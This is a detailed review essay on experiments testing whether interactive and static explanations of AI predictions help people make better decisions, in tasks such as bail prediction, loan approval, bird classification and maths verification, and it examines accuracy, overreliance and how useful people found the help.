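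With 216 people judging ten cases each, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 3 points. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from interaction very unlikely, but it could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points. A benefit that small, if real, might still be worth having in a court that decides thousands of cases, if the court had time for the extra six minutes.

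In the bail tasks, no group did significantly better or worse than any other, including the group with no help. In BIOS, live help raised accuracy on familiar biographies by 9 or 10 points, whether it was static or interactive, while training alone had almost no effect. Most of the benefit probably came from seeing the model's answer. Copying that answer every time would have raised people's accuracy by about another ten points.

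On out-of-distribution defendants, people who had interactive training and then no live help scored about 60 per cent in both bail tasks, around 4 points more than people who had explanations throughout. Liu and colleagues take this as a hint that live interactive help may hurt performance. The result would also fit the idea that people learn something from what-if queries but stop using it once a prediction is on the screen.

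But the differences between groups were not significant in either task. In COMPAS, this group also got easier cases. The model was about 58 per cent accurate on them, against 56 per cent on the fully static group's cases. Liu and colleagues therefore relied on accuracy gain, which compares people with the model on the same cases. By that measure, the group beat the model by only 1.5 percentage points in COMPAS. A new experiment is needed to test whether the pattern holds.

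No group achieved complementary performance. On familiar cases, every group was significantly less accurate than the model alone in every task. On out-of-distribution cases, some groups were slightly more accurate than the model in the bail tasks, but never significantly so, and all groups remained clearly less accurate in BIOS. The gap between people and the model was nearly always smaller on out-of-distribution cases. For ICPSR, at least part of that reduction comes from how the researchers selected the pool.

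### Agreement with wrong predictions

Being able to question the model did not make people follow its mistakes less often, contrary to what Liu and colleagues had hoped. In ICPSR, people with interactive explanations throughout had the highest overreliance of all six groups, although it was not significantly higher than with static explanations. In COMPAS, people agreed with 79.7 per cent of the wrong predictions about familiar defendants when they had static explanations, and with 81.5 per cent when they had interactive ones.

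Most of this agreement would have occurred without any reliance on the model. The unassisted COMPAS group, which never saw a prediction, gave the same wrong answer as the model in 71.8 per cent of the familiar cases that the model got wrong. People and the model were probably reacting to the same obvious signs, such as a long criminal record, in cases where those signs were misleading. Live help accounts for only the remaining 8 to 10 percentage points.

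Comparing agreement with right and wrong predictions is more telling. In COMPAS, people with interactive explanations agreed with 82.0 per cent of the right predictions about familiar defendants and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. In ICPSR, only the fully interactive group agreed with wrong predictions about familiar defendants significantly more often than with right ones. This could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons, but there is no sign that querying the model helped people see where it had gone wrong.

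People did much better in BIOS. They agreed with correct predictions about 20 points more often than with wrong ones, and up to 40 points more often when the biographies were short. They know what surgeons and teachers do, so they could tell when a prediction made no sense. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people need knowledge of the task to spot an error.

In the COMPAS task, people did no better than chance at choosing which predictions about familiar defendants to overrule. By the earlier formula for accuracy gain, about 32 per cent of their disagreements with the model were right with static explanations and 34 per cent with interactive ones, while the model was wrong in 33 and 35 per cent of the cases those groups saw. On younger defendants, about half of their disagreements were right, slightly more than the 43 or 44 per cent expected by chance, but not enough to make them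 more accurate than the model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the model was less reliable on younger defendants, because they agreed with it less often on those cases. But in COMPAS, the unassisted group's agreement with the model also fell, from 75.0 per cent on familiar defendants to 70.7 per cent on younger ones, and this group never saw the model's predictions. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the results for people who saw the predictions with static explanations throughout, whose agreement hardly changed, at 78.1 per cent on familiar defendants and 77.5 per cent on younger ones. A simpler explanation is that people's own rules of thumb match the model's less closely when the defendant is young.

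In BIOS, by contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the short biographies. Liu and colleagues think that a long biography makes readers confident enough to overrule the model, sometimes when it is right, and that they are more willing to defer when the biography is very short. That would help explain why people with interactive explanations still did much worse than the model on the longer biographies.

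### Help that people called useful

After the test, Liu and colleagues asked people whether the live help had been useful. In COMPAS, 52.3 per cent of people with static explanations throughout said it had, compared with 80.6 per cent of people with interactive ones. Perceived usefulness was also significantly higher with interactive explanations in ICPSR, but did not differ significantly in BIOS.

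These answers have little to do with how much the help improved people's decisions. Live help improved decisions only in BIOS, where making it interactive did not clearly change what people thought of it. In COMPAS, four out of five people called the interactive help useful, yet they were about as accurate as people who had no help. They scored 59.4 per cent on familiar defendants, compared with 60.0 per cent without help, and 56.3 per cent on younger defendants, compared with 54.5 per cent without help.

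People who had interactive training followed by static live help saw the same display during the test as people who had static explanations throughout. Yet in the COMPAS survey, 69.0 per cent of the first group called that display useful, compared with 52.3 per cent of the second, a significant difference. The first group was no more accurate.

This may have happened because trying out the model in training made people feel they understood the coloured features, whether or not they did. They might also have liked the training and rated what came after more favourably as a result, since interactive training itself got higher marks than static training in COMPAS. Or they might have understood the display better, but in a way that didn't help them predict what a defendant would do. The survey can't separate these possibilities. The corresponding difference in ICPSR was not significant, so the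 effect may also be smaller than the COMPAS figures suggest.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that interaction makes a difficult task feel easier. Most people have read biographies, but few have predicted whether a stranger will commit a crime. This explanation seems plausible, but BIOS also differs from the bail tasks in using text and offering five answers, and one easy task is not enough to show that difficulty is the cause. They also describe revealing the correct answers only during training, which may matter because participants who never learn how they did on the test cases have to judge the help by how it felt to use.

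### Age, race and sex in the exit survey

The bail participants also had to name the three features that had most influenced their own predictions. For this analysis, Liu and colleagues combined the two groups with only static explanations and compared them with the three groups with any interaction. In ICPSR, people with interaction named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often. In COMPAS, they named race and sex more often, and charge severity less often. Liu and colleagues concluded that people with interaction were more likely to "fixate on demographic features", and that interactive explanations might reinforce people's existing biases.

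The COMPAS differences were real but moderate. In Liu's figures, race made up 11.6 per cent of answers with interaction and 7.9 per cent without, and sex made up 11.2 per cent with interaction and 8.6 per cent without. The figures for all seven features add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of answers rather than of people. If everyone named three features, about 35 per cent of people with interaction named race, compared with 24 per cent without.

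It's less clear that this was a mistake. Liu and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly each correlated with what happened to the defendants. In COMPAS, the top three were prior crimes, age and race, so people who named race more often gave answers closer to the data. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the emphasis on race might be justified to some extent. They also write that in both bail tasks, people with interaction were less likely to identify the important features, but in their COMPAS figures, the top three features made up a larger share of answers with interaction (58.9 per cent) than without (55.5 per cent).

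The ICPSR result fits their claim better. The strongest features in ICPSR were earlier failures to appear, prior arrests and prior convictions, and people with interactive explanations named all three less often. The rise in mentions of sex in COMPAS also fits, because sex had the weakest correlation of the seven features.

A feature can be a good predictor and still be a bad reason to keep someone in jail. Liu and colleagues included race and gender to find out how people would use them, and say that a system in real use should leave them out. Even if the people who named race were reading the data correctly, a court might not want an interface that draws attention to it. When people learn an accurate but unwelcome fact about a dataset from an interface, the problem is different from when the interface reinforces their prejudices, and so is the remedy. Removing race from the model and the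 screen would solve the first problem, but it would do less about a user who already believes that young men are dangerous and looks for confirmation.

The survey also recorded what people said rather than what they did. Someone who has just changed a defendant's race in a menu and watched the prediction may be more aware of race as a factor, or more willing to mention it, without giving it any more weight. In the researchers' pilot interviews, most people avoided talking about race. People's predictions would give a better test. If interaction reinforces racial bias, a defendant's race should affect predictions more among people who had interactive explanations than among those who had static ones, after allowing for the defendant's record.

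Liu and colleagues also point out that people's disagreements with the model were worse when they had live interactive help. They state this as a finding in their introduction, although the difference was not significant. The comparison group had no live help, so the two groups differed both in whether they saw the model's answer and in whether they could query it. In COMPAS, the fully interactive group's disagreements were about as good as the fully static group's. Liu and colleagues call their survey analysis exploratory and the concern about bias preliminary, and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

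### Many changes at once

Besides the ability to edit, the interactive version had the table of weights and the adjustable highlights, which the static version lacked. After the pilot, the researchers added an animated video on how to use the controls and reminders of how many cases people had used them on. People with the static version could not look up a feature's weight, so the two versions being compared did not offer the same information.

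The package as a whole did not improve accuracy, so no single part of it can have helped much, unless another part did harm. The results that did differ are harder to attribute. Higher ratings could have come from the sliders, the table, the video or the extra time that people spent on each case. The table alone could also have produced the survey result, since it listed the features next to their weights. To find out what editing contributes, researchers would need to test the sliders and the table in separate groups.

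People also had very little time to learn from their queries. The researchers had planned ten training cases but cut them to five or six after crowdworkers complained about the length. People with interactive explanations throughout took about 14 minutes to complete 26 bail cases, the instructions and the survey. That is about half a minute per case, enough for at most three queries if each takes ten seconds. A court official who used the tool every day for a month might learn things about it that people couldn't learn in one short session.

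Some queries would have misled even a careful user. The ICPSR model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, so anyone who moved the age slider from 30 to 20 got a confident-looking prediction for an age outside the training data. Liu and colleagues later proposed telling users how closely a case resembles the training data, which would be just as useful for profiles that users make up.

The patterns were hard to understand even though the models were simple. The ICPSR model, for example, associated violent crimes with keeping to the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suppose that people accused of violence have more to lose by breaking those terms. A user who changes the offence to a violent one and sees the predicted risk fall could easily decide that the model is broken and start to overrule it when it is right. Liu and colleagues expect such problems to be worse with deep learning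 models, which can combine features in ways that a table of weights would not show.

The participants were crowdworkers, who have less experience with these decisions than judges. Liu and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that crowdworkers do better than chance, that judges also find the task difficult, and that the people and the model were close enough in accuracy that a team might beat both. A judge might not have done much better with only these seven features. But in a real bail hearing, a judge also hears from the defendant and the lawyers, and may learn things that aren't in the model's data. People who have only the same information as the model have fewer grounds for correcting it, so the experiment may underestimate what a judge with a what-if tool could do.

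### What the researchers did next

Besides the warning about unfamiliar cases, Liu and colleagues suggested showing generated counterfactuals, because people may not be able to think of useful edits on their own. They also suggested asking people directly whether they agree with a prediction, then helping them explore the features with that question in mind. Both changes would make an open-ended tool more guided, much as Kölmel and colleagues recommend for beginners.

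Their later projects moved away from giving people more controls. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues propose showing each person only those of the model's reasons that match what they care about. They argue that human explanations are selective in this way and that AI explanations usually aren't. This could make explanations easier to take in, but it is risky if people prefer reasons that confirm what they already think.

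*Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), a doctoral thesis, covers conditional delegation, in which people write rules for when to trust a model instead of judging every case with its help. Lai tested this with a model that detects toxic online comments, using rules based on the words in a comment, and again considered cases unlike the training data. People who work this way need to know where a model is reliable, which the bail participants failed to work out one case at a time.

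Neither thesis compares static and interactive explanations using new participants. Liu's 2024 thesis presents the 2021 experiments again, with the same conclusion that interactive explanations may not improve people's decisions and may reinforce their biases. The thesis also covers showing people similar past cases as examples, chosen by models that Liu trained to judge similarity more as people do. In experiments with butterflies and moths, people made more accurate decisions with these examples than with examples chosen by an ordinary model.

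## Other experiments on the accuracy of assisted decisions

Experiments on tasks involving birds, loans, news stories and word puzzles also found no clear gain in accuracy from interaction, which suggests that the bail result isn't due only to how poorly people and models predict reoffending. Accuracy rose in a few studies, mostly ones in which the AI was wrong unusually often. Few researchers also compared perceived usefulness, and in one clinical study people seemed to do better with the explanation they liked less.

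### Steering a bird classifier

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people choose which parts of a photograph a bird classifier should use. The classifier finds the 50 most similar photographs in its training data, divides the new photograph into a grid of 49 patches, and compares these with the matching patches in the training photographs. The static explanation showed five training photographs of the predicted species and marked the patches that matched best. In the interactive version, people could also select patches and see a new prediction. In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, but identified it correctly when the user added the beak.

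The 18 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, had to accept or reject the classifier's original prediction. They made 1,400 decisions about a set of images, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

| Classifier's original prediction | Correct decisions, static | Correct decisions, interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |
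| All | 72.7% | 73.6% |

The overall difference was not significant. Judging by how much accuracy varied between batches of 20 decisions, its margin of error is about 6 points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare how useful people found the two versions.

People with the interactive version tried about two selections per image, and the results influenced their decisions. They accepted 91 per cent of correct predictions that stayed the same, but only 75 per cent of those that changed. They rejected 53 per cent of wrong predictions that stayed the same, and 65 per cent of those that changed to the right species. It makes sense to trust a prediction more if it stays the same when tested. Judging from the published averages, roughly a quarter of the correct predictions changed, compared with more than half of the wrong ones. But someone who relied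 only on whether the prediction changed would have been right at most about 73 per cent of the time, which people already achieved with the static photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the birds were too easy to see. Most were in the centre of the picture, so the classifier was already using the right part of it. In other cases the classifier stayed wrong whichever patches people chose.

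The even split between right and wrong predictions also makes the participants' performance look better, because accepting every prediction would have scored only 50 per cent. If the classifier were more than about 82 per cent accurate, and people still accepted 87 per cent of right predictions and rejected 59 per cent of wrong ones, they would do worse than someone who accepted every prediction.

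### Loans with a dashboard or a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether explanations work better as a conversation. Participants from Prolific, a recruitment website, judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven features such as income and credit history. They judged each applicant first alone, then again after seeing a model's advice, which was right 70 per cent of the time.

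One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature contributions, a generated counterfactual and a tool for what-if queries. Two groups got the same explanations from a chatbot operated with buttons and menus, and one of these chatbots steered people towards the features they had said mattered most. The four groups had 245 people in total. The researchers later added 61 people who could type questions to a chatbot that used GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

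He and colleagues report accuracy and agreement with the advice for each group. These figures are enough to estimate, to within about two points, how often people were right when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with advice | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 76% | 30% | 22 |
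| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 86% | 15% | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 89% | 90% | 13% | 52 |
| Chatbot with steering | 64% | 85% | 85% | 15% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 87% | 7% | 62 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the model alone. People given explanations followed the model's advice more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate on the seven loans where it was right and less accurate on the three where it was wrong.

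The GPT-4 group did worst when the advice was wrong. By the earlier formula for accuracy gain, only about 18 per cent of this group's disagreements with the model were right, compared with about 35 per cent in the group that saw only advice. Disagreeing at random would have been right 30 per cent of the time. The 18 per cent is rough because people in the GPT-4 group disagreed with the model only about once each. The GPT-4 group also spent nearly three times as long on the task as people who had no explanation.

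He and colleagues think the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Their evidence is that people who reported more understanding and trust also relied on the model more when it was wrong. But someone who already trusted AI might give high ratings and follow bad advice without having this illusion.

The chatbots scored slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness, but the difference wasn't significant. The group that saw only advice had no explanation to rate, and no group had a purely static explanation. The experiment therefore compares ways of delivering a whole set of explanations. It can't show what the what-if tool contributed, or whether people would have rated a static explanation lower.

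### Correcting a fact-checker

Users may get more from interaction when they can see what the model got wrong. In *Believe it or not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) built a system that predicts whether a news claim is true. It finds articles about the claim, estimates whether each headline supports or denies it, estimates how reputable each source is, and combines these estimates into a verdict. Its two linear classifiers, one for headlines and one for verdicts, were each about 70 per cent accurate.

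In the main comparison, 109 crowdworkers judged whether each of five claims was true or false and stated their confidence. For 51 participants, the system's estimates were fixed. The other 58 could use sliders to change the reputation of a source or the stance of a headline, and the verdict updated immediately. Depending on their confidence, participants gained up to 20 points for a right answer and lost up to 20 for a wrong one.

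People with sliders earned 1.7 points more per claim, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.17). Changing a fully confident wrong answer to a fully confident right one adds 40 points, so the difference equals about four such corrections in every 100 answers.

People with sliders scored higher on average on the three claims where the system was less accurate. On the two claims it handled well, the typical score was about the same in both groups, but the weaker scores were lower with sliders. One of the difficult claims was a false report that the golfer Tiger Woods had been suspended over a drug test. Many of the articles denied it, but the system classified them as supporting it, probably because its training data contained many articles supporting another claim about Woods. Anyone who read the headlines could see this mistake and correct it with the sliders. The bail participants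 had nothing comparable to check, since a list of prior arrests doesn't show whether someone will be arrested again.

It's unclear whether moving the sliders is what helped. About 79 per cent of the slider group used them on the first claim, but only about 45 per cent did on each of the last three, and those who used them scored no better than those who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people learned from the first claim to doubt the system, and then did better on the second even without touching the sliders. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that people who could interact with wrong predictions were often able to improve their performance.

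In a separate experiment with 113 people and no sliders, seeing wrong estimates of the headlines' stance made people's judgements significantly worse, so doubting the estimates could be useful. Comments on the system were mostly positive, but the researchers did not compare ratings of the fixed and adjustable versions. One participant asked the researchers not to offer the stance sliders because they were confusing, but said they became clear with practice.

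### Counterfactuals that therapists could only read

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance in a clinical task. They call the counterfactuals "what-if" explanations, but users saw them as generated text and could not edit anything. In one example, the text explained that two measurements of the shoulder and elbow would have to fall to certain values for the predicted score to drop from full to limited range of motion. The study is therefore evidence about the content of counterfactuals rather than about interaction.

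Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth. They scored each movement, then saw a neural network's score and could revise their own. Everyone scored eight cases with each of two displays. One showed a chart of the three most important features, and the other added counterfactual text to the same chart. The network was wrong in five of the eight cases.

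Wrong outputs lowered people's F1 scores with either display, but less so with counterfactuals. The F1 score combines how many cases of a given kind a person finds with how often the person is right in naming them. Laypeople's scores fell by 14 points with counterfactuals and 18 without, while therapists' scores fell by 2.8 points with counterfactuals and 8.6 without.

The paper's main result is a 21 per cent reduction in overreliance, but this figure combines two effects. With counterfactuals, people accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs they saw, but also 10 fewer of the 51 right ones, a net gain of 29 correct decisions out of 136. If people rejected outputs at the same rates in other settings, counterfactuals would make them less accurate when the network was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. The network would probably exceed that level in ordinary use, since it had F1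 scores of 0.93 and 0.79 on the two parts of the assessment in the researchers' tests.

The counts also seem too large for the explanation alone to account for. On the wrong outputs, laypeople made 28 more correct decisions out of 50 with counterfactuals, but the counterfactuals prevented only four points of F1 loss relative to their own first judgements. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference in correct decisions may have existed before people saw the network's answer, for example if one display came with easier videos.

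People rated the display without counterfactuals as significantly more useful, even though they made fewer correct decisions with it. They also said it took less effort. Counterfactuals added about 18 seconds to each decision, and one therapist said the text could be confusing. Overall, eight people preferred the display with counterfactuals, eight preferred the one without, and one was neutral. Lee and Chew think a visual design might make counterfactuals easier to use. But if counterfactuals helped by slowing people down and making them think, an easier display might help less.

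Another comparison of static explanations showed no consistent effect of counterfactuals on agreement with a model. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared counterfactuals, rules and feature importance as explanations of predictions about business processes. In the group with high perceived accuracy, people who received counterfactuals agreed with the AI most. But they had agreed with it slightly more before they saw the explanation, so the counterfactuals can't explain their higher agreement.

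### Experiments with language models

In newer experiments, people judge the output of language models, usually without editing an input. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) recruited 290 people through Prolific, showed them sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. GPT-4 had produced the AI's answers in advance, and the researchers set the accuracy of those answers at 70 per cent.

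Participants solved puzzles in one of five groups. One group had no AI, one saw a recommendation, and one saw a recommendation with a static explanation. The other two could explore other interpretations of the words, one with a recommendation and one without. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

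But the recommendations did change which errors people made. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Let *H* be the share of present themes that a person reports, and *F* the share of absent themes that they report by mistake. *Z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

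$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here *d′* is the person's sensitivity and *c* is their threshold. Someone with a threshold of 0 might find 84 per cent of the present themes and wrongly report 16 per cent of the absent ones. If their threshold drops by 0.3 and their sensitivity stays the same, they find 90 per cent of the present themes but wrongly report 24 per cent of the absent ones. With equal numbers of present and absent themes, accuracy falls only from 84 to 83 per cent, but 50 per cent more false matches could matter a great deal in a police investigation.

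Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered people's threshold by 0.19, a recommendation with a static explanation lowered it by 0.34, and a recommendation with interactive exploration lowered it by 0.21. Exploration without a recommendation had no significant effect. This suggests that the recommendation affected the threshold more than exploration did.

The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", was not necessarily a change for the worse, because people were already very reluctant to report a theme. Their estimated starting threshold was 1.16, where zero is neutral. Benk and Miller also claim that experts are just as susceptible, but their "experts" were laypeople who knew more about this kind of puzzle, so the claim may not hold for professionals.

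*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) had people argue with an AI about graduate admissions. People assessed how much each attribute of an applicant should count, and the system gave its own assessment. They then discussed their disagreements through a language model, which also scored the strength of people's arguments, and the system could revise its assessment in response. People made more accurate decisions with this system than with a conventional AI assistant that explained its predictions.

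The advice itself could change during the discussion, so the experiment tested more than an explanation of a fixed prediction. The researchers also chose cases that were difficult for both people and AI. Their linear model was 80 per cent accurate on the full test set but only about 50 per cent on the chosen cases, so people had many more errors to catch than they would have with ordinary applications.

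The clearest gain comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers also worked on the bird experiment. In this study, 125 undergraduates checked worked solutions to school maths problems, in displays generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats: plain text, highlighted text shown step by step, a code-like format, or a diagram.

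| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text, though not significantly faster. They also generally rated the interactive formats higher. However, they could only move through the solution, not change a number and see what followed. The interactive formats also had colours, a summary of the problem and a two-panel layout, any of which could have made the errors easier to find.

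Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who marked everything wrong would have scored 90 per cent, above every group's average. The share of students who found the wrong step is more convincing, because they couldn't find it just by being suspicious. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment can't show much about whether the new formats led people to reject good answers. Zhou and colleagues also give the same overall test result for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time, which is almost certainly a reporting mistake. Their separate comparisons with plain text do differ, and they support the gains in accuracy.

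### When accuracy rose, and when it didn't

| Study | What people could do | How often the AI was wrong | Accuracy compared with the control group | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, birds | Choose image patches | 50% | No significant change | Not compared |
| He and colleagues, loans | Ask what-if and other questions | 30% | No significant change | Similar across interfaces |
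| Nguyen and colleagues, news | Correct intermediate estimates | Varied by claim | No significant change in points | Not compared |
| Benk and Miller, words | Explore interpretations | 30% | No significant change | Usefulness not compared |
| *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, admissions | Argue with the AI | About 50% | Higher | Not compared here |
| Zhou and colleagues, maths | Step through a solution | 90% | Higher | Generally higher |
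| Lee and Chew, stroke | Read a counterfactual | 62.5% | More correct decisions | Lower |

None of these experiments reproduced the bail result, in which usefulness ratings rose sharply while accuracy stayed the same. Most couldn't have, because they didn't compare the usefulness of static and interactive help. The finding that editing inputs didn't improve accuracy therefore has broader support than the finding that it raised usefulness ratings alone.

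Interaction seems to help when it makes errors easier to check. A student can verify a line of arithmetic, and a reader can see that a headline contradicts a claim. This fits Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation should let people verify the answer. But the bird experiment suggests that interaction helps little when a static display already lets people check. People could compare the bird with five photographs of the predicted species, and choosing patches added little.

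The AI's error rate also matters. All three of the higher results in the table come from tests where the AI was wrong in about half the cases or more. In such tests, an explanation can raise accuracy by making people more suspicious of every prediction, even if it doesn't help them tell good predictions from bad. In the two studies where the AI was right 70 per cent of the time, accuracy stayed about the same, and in the loan study people with explanations did much worse when the advice was wrong. To find out whether an interactive explanation would help a loan officer, researchers would need to test people with an AI that errs about as often as the one she would use at work, and report accuracy on right and wrong predictions separately.

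## Experiments on how well people learn to predict a model

An interactive explanation might fail to improve people's decisions because they learned nothing about the model, or because what they learned did not help with the decision. To find out which, researchers have to test what people learned about the model. In an experiment on university admissions, people who could edit the inputs correctly answered clearly more questions about the model than people who could not. In an experiment on hotel reviews, people saw the model's response to hundreds of texts but still guessed its predictions little better than chance.

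### Twelve questions about an admissions model

Cheng and colleagues invented 100 applicants to a master's programme, each with fifteen attributes, using a public university's published statistics. Two of the researchers labelled each applicant by hand with one of the four decisions, and the linear model learned from those labels.

The results cover 199 crowdworkers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to five groups in August 2018. Two groups had an interactive explanation and two had a static one. Within each pair, one group also saw the model's workings in a bar chart, which showed how the weighted attributes added up and where the cut-offs between decisions were. The control group saw only a list of the attributes.

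Everyone then took the twelve-question quiz, with a bonus for correct answers. In four questions, people chose which of several changes would help an applicant most. In five, they predicted a decision or picked the applicant with the best chance out of three. The other three were about the attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. In one of these, people had to say whether an applicant's chance of acceptance would go up, go down or stay the same if their "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Common sense isn't enough to answer these three questions, but Cheng and colleagues report only the total score, so it's unclear how much of any gain came from them.

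Each group's average follows from the regression results in the paper.

| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes taken | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

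Cheng and colleagues estimated that with interactive explanations, participants gave 2.06 more correct answers, rated their own understanding 0.51 points higher and spent 4.75 more minutes. These estimates are slightly too high because the regression has no separate term for the control group, so its baseline mixes that group with the static group that couldn't see the model's workings. Comparing the interactive and static groups directly gives 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers, just under 0.4 points and a little over four minutes. The gain in correct answers is still far too large to attribute to chance, but the gain in self-rated understanding is barely statistically significant.

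The paper also reports that all four interfaces led to significantly better scores than the control page. But in its table, the static version that hid the model's workings added 0.55 correct answers with a margin of error of about 0.9, so that improvement was not significant. People who used this version scrolled through twenty applicants and the model's decisions on them, and they may have learned nothing from it.

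Judging by the answer options in the sample questions, guessing would have given about four correct answers. The best group got about three and a half more than that, but still missed four or five questions, even though the model was linear and the group could edit it freely and see how it worked.

### What the quiz score might include

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, object that Cheng and colleagues can't be sure the explanations caused the improvement, because they did not test people's intuition beforehand. This objection seems too strong. Random assignment should spread good intuition evenly across the groups, and people in the control group, who had only their intuition and no explanation, did barely better than guessing. A test beforehand would have made the comparison more precise and shown how much each person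 learned.

A more serious doubt is that people may have had the interface in front of them while they took the quiz. Cheng and colleagues describe the recorded time as time spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz questions. Someone with the interactive version could then have entered the applicant from a question and read off the decision, so the score would partly measure how well people could look up an answer. Looking up answers is useful, and an applicant with a what-if tool at home could do it too, but it differs from predicting the model without the tool. The average score of 7.5 suggests that most people didn't look up every answer they could have.

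The interactive groups also spent longer on the task and could see predictions that the static groups never saw, so control over the inputs may not be the only reason they did better.

Seeing the model's workings raised scores by 0.6 to 0.8 correct answers in the direct comparison, but barely changed people's ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the model was. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Those with a bachelor's degree got about one more answer right, though their self-ratings were no higher. Neither education nor technical experience changed how much the explanations helped.

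### Better understanding and the same trust

Average trust was between 4.5 and 4.7 on the seven-point scale in all five groups, and none of the differences was significant. Each comparison with the control group has a margin of error of about half a point, so a small effect is still possible. But people who answered nearly three more questions correctly than the control group reported almost exactly the same trust.

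Participants' comments help explain why. One thought the algorithm was reliable because it took many factors into account, but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Another wanted to make their case to the admissions officer in an in-person interview. Others thought a program would miss exceptional circumstances. A what-if tool doesn't address these objections, because they are about who makes the decision.

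The hidden names also made some people suspicious. One wrote that they couldn't fully trust the model because the mystery variables had a lot of weight. Cheng and colleagues argue that this can't have affected their main results, since all five groups saw the unnamed attributes. But people have to learn something about the model before they can know that an unnamed attribute has a lot of weight, and those who can change that attribute are the most likely to find out. Interaction may have raised some people's trust by making the model clearer and lowered other people's by showing them something they disliked, in which case the averages would look the same.

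Understanding a model need not always increase trust in it. An applicant who learns that the model depends heavily on something irrelevant ought to trust it less.

### Hundreds of queries, and guesses close to chance

Arora and colleagues tested people on models that classified whole texts, rather than the fifteen mostly familiar attributes used in the admissions model. Their 173 participants tried to work out how a classifier distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people can tell apart only slightly better than chance. Participants guessed how the classifier would label each review, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence.

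Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, with one test review after every two training reviews. Explanations appeared only during training. In both phases, every group, including the control groups, saw the new prediction and confidence after each edit. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding highlighting to what-if queries, but not the effect of the queries themselves.

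The experiment used two classifiers, a linear model in which each word counted separately and a model based on BERT. For BERT, the researchers compared highlights from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one review, and from Integrated Gradients. They also trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, where it matched BERT's answer 88 per cent of the time. One group saw highlights from this imitation model. Another saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words it associated most strongly with genuine reviews and the 20 it associated most strongly with fake ones.

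| Help during training, BERT classifier | Correct guesses of its prediction | Cut in confidence at test | Predictions reversed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Imitation model's highlights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Imitation model's highlights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

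No kind of help significantly improved how accurately people predicted either classifier's output. Even for the linear classifier, they were right only 53 per cent of the time without highlights and 55 per cent with them, when chance was about 50 per cent. By then a typical participant had seen the classifier's response to about 225 different texts. Arora and colleagues consider this stronger negative evidence than that from earlier studies, because participants in those studies couldn't test their own inputs.

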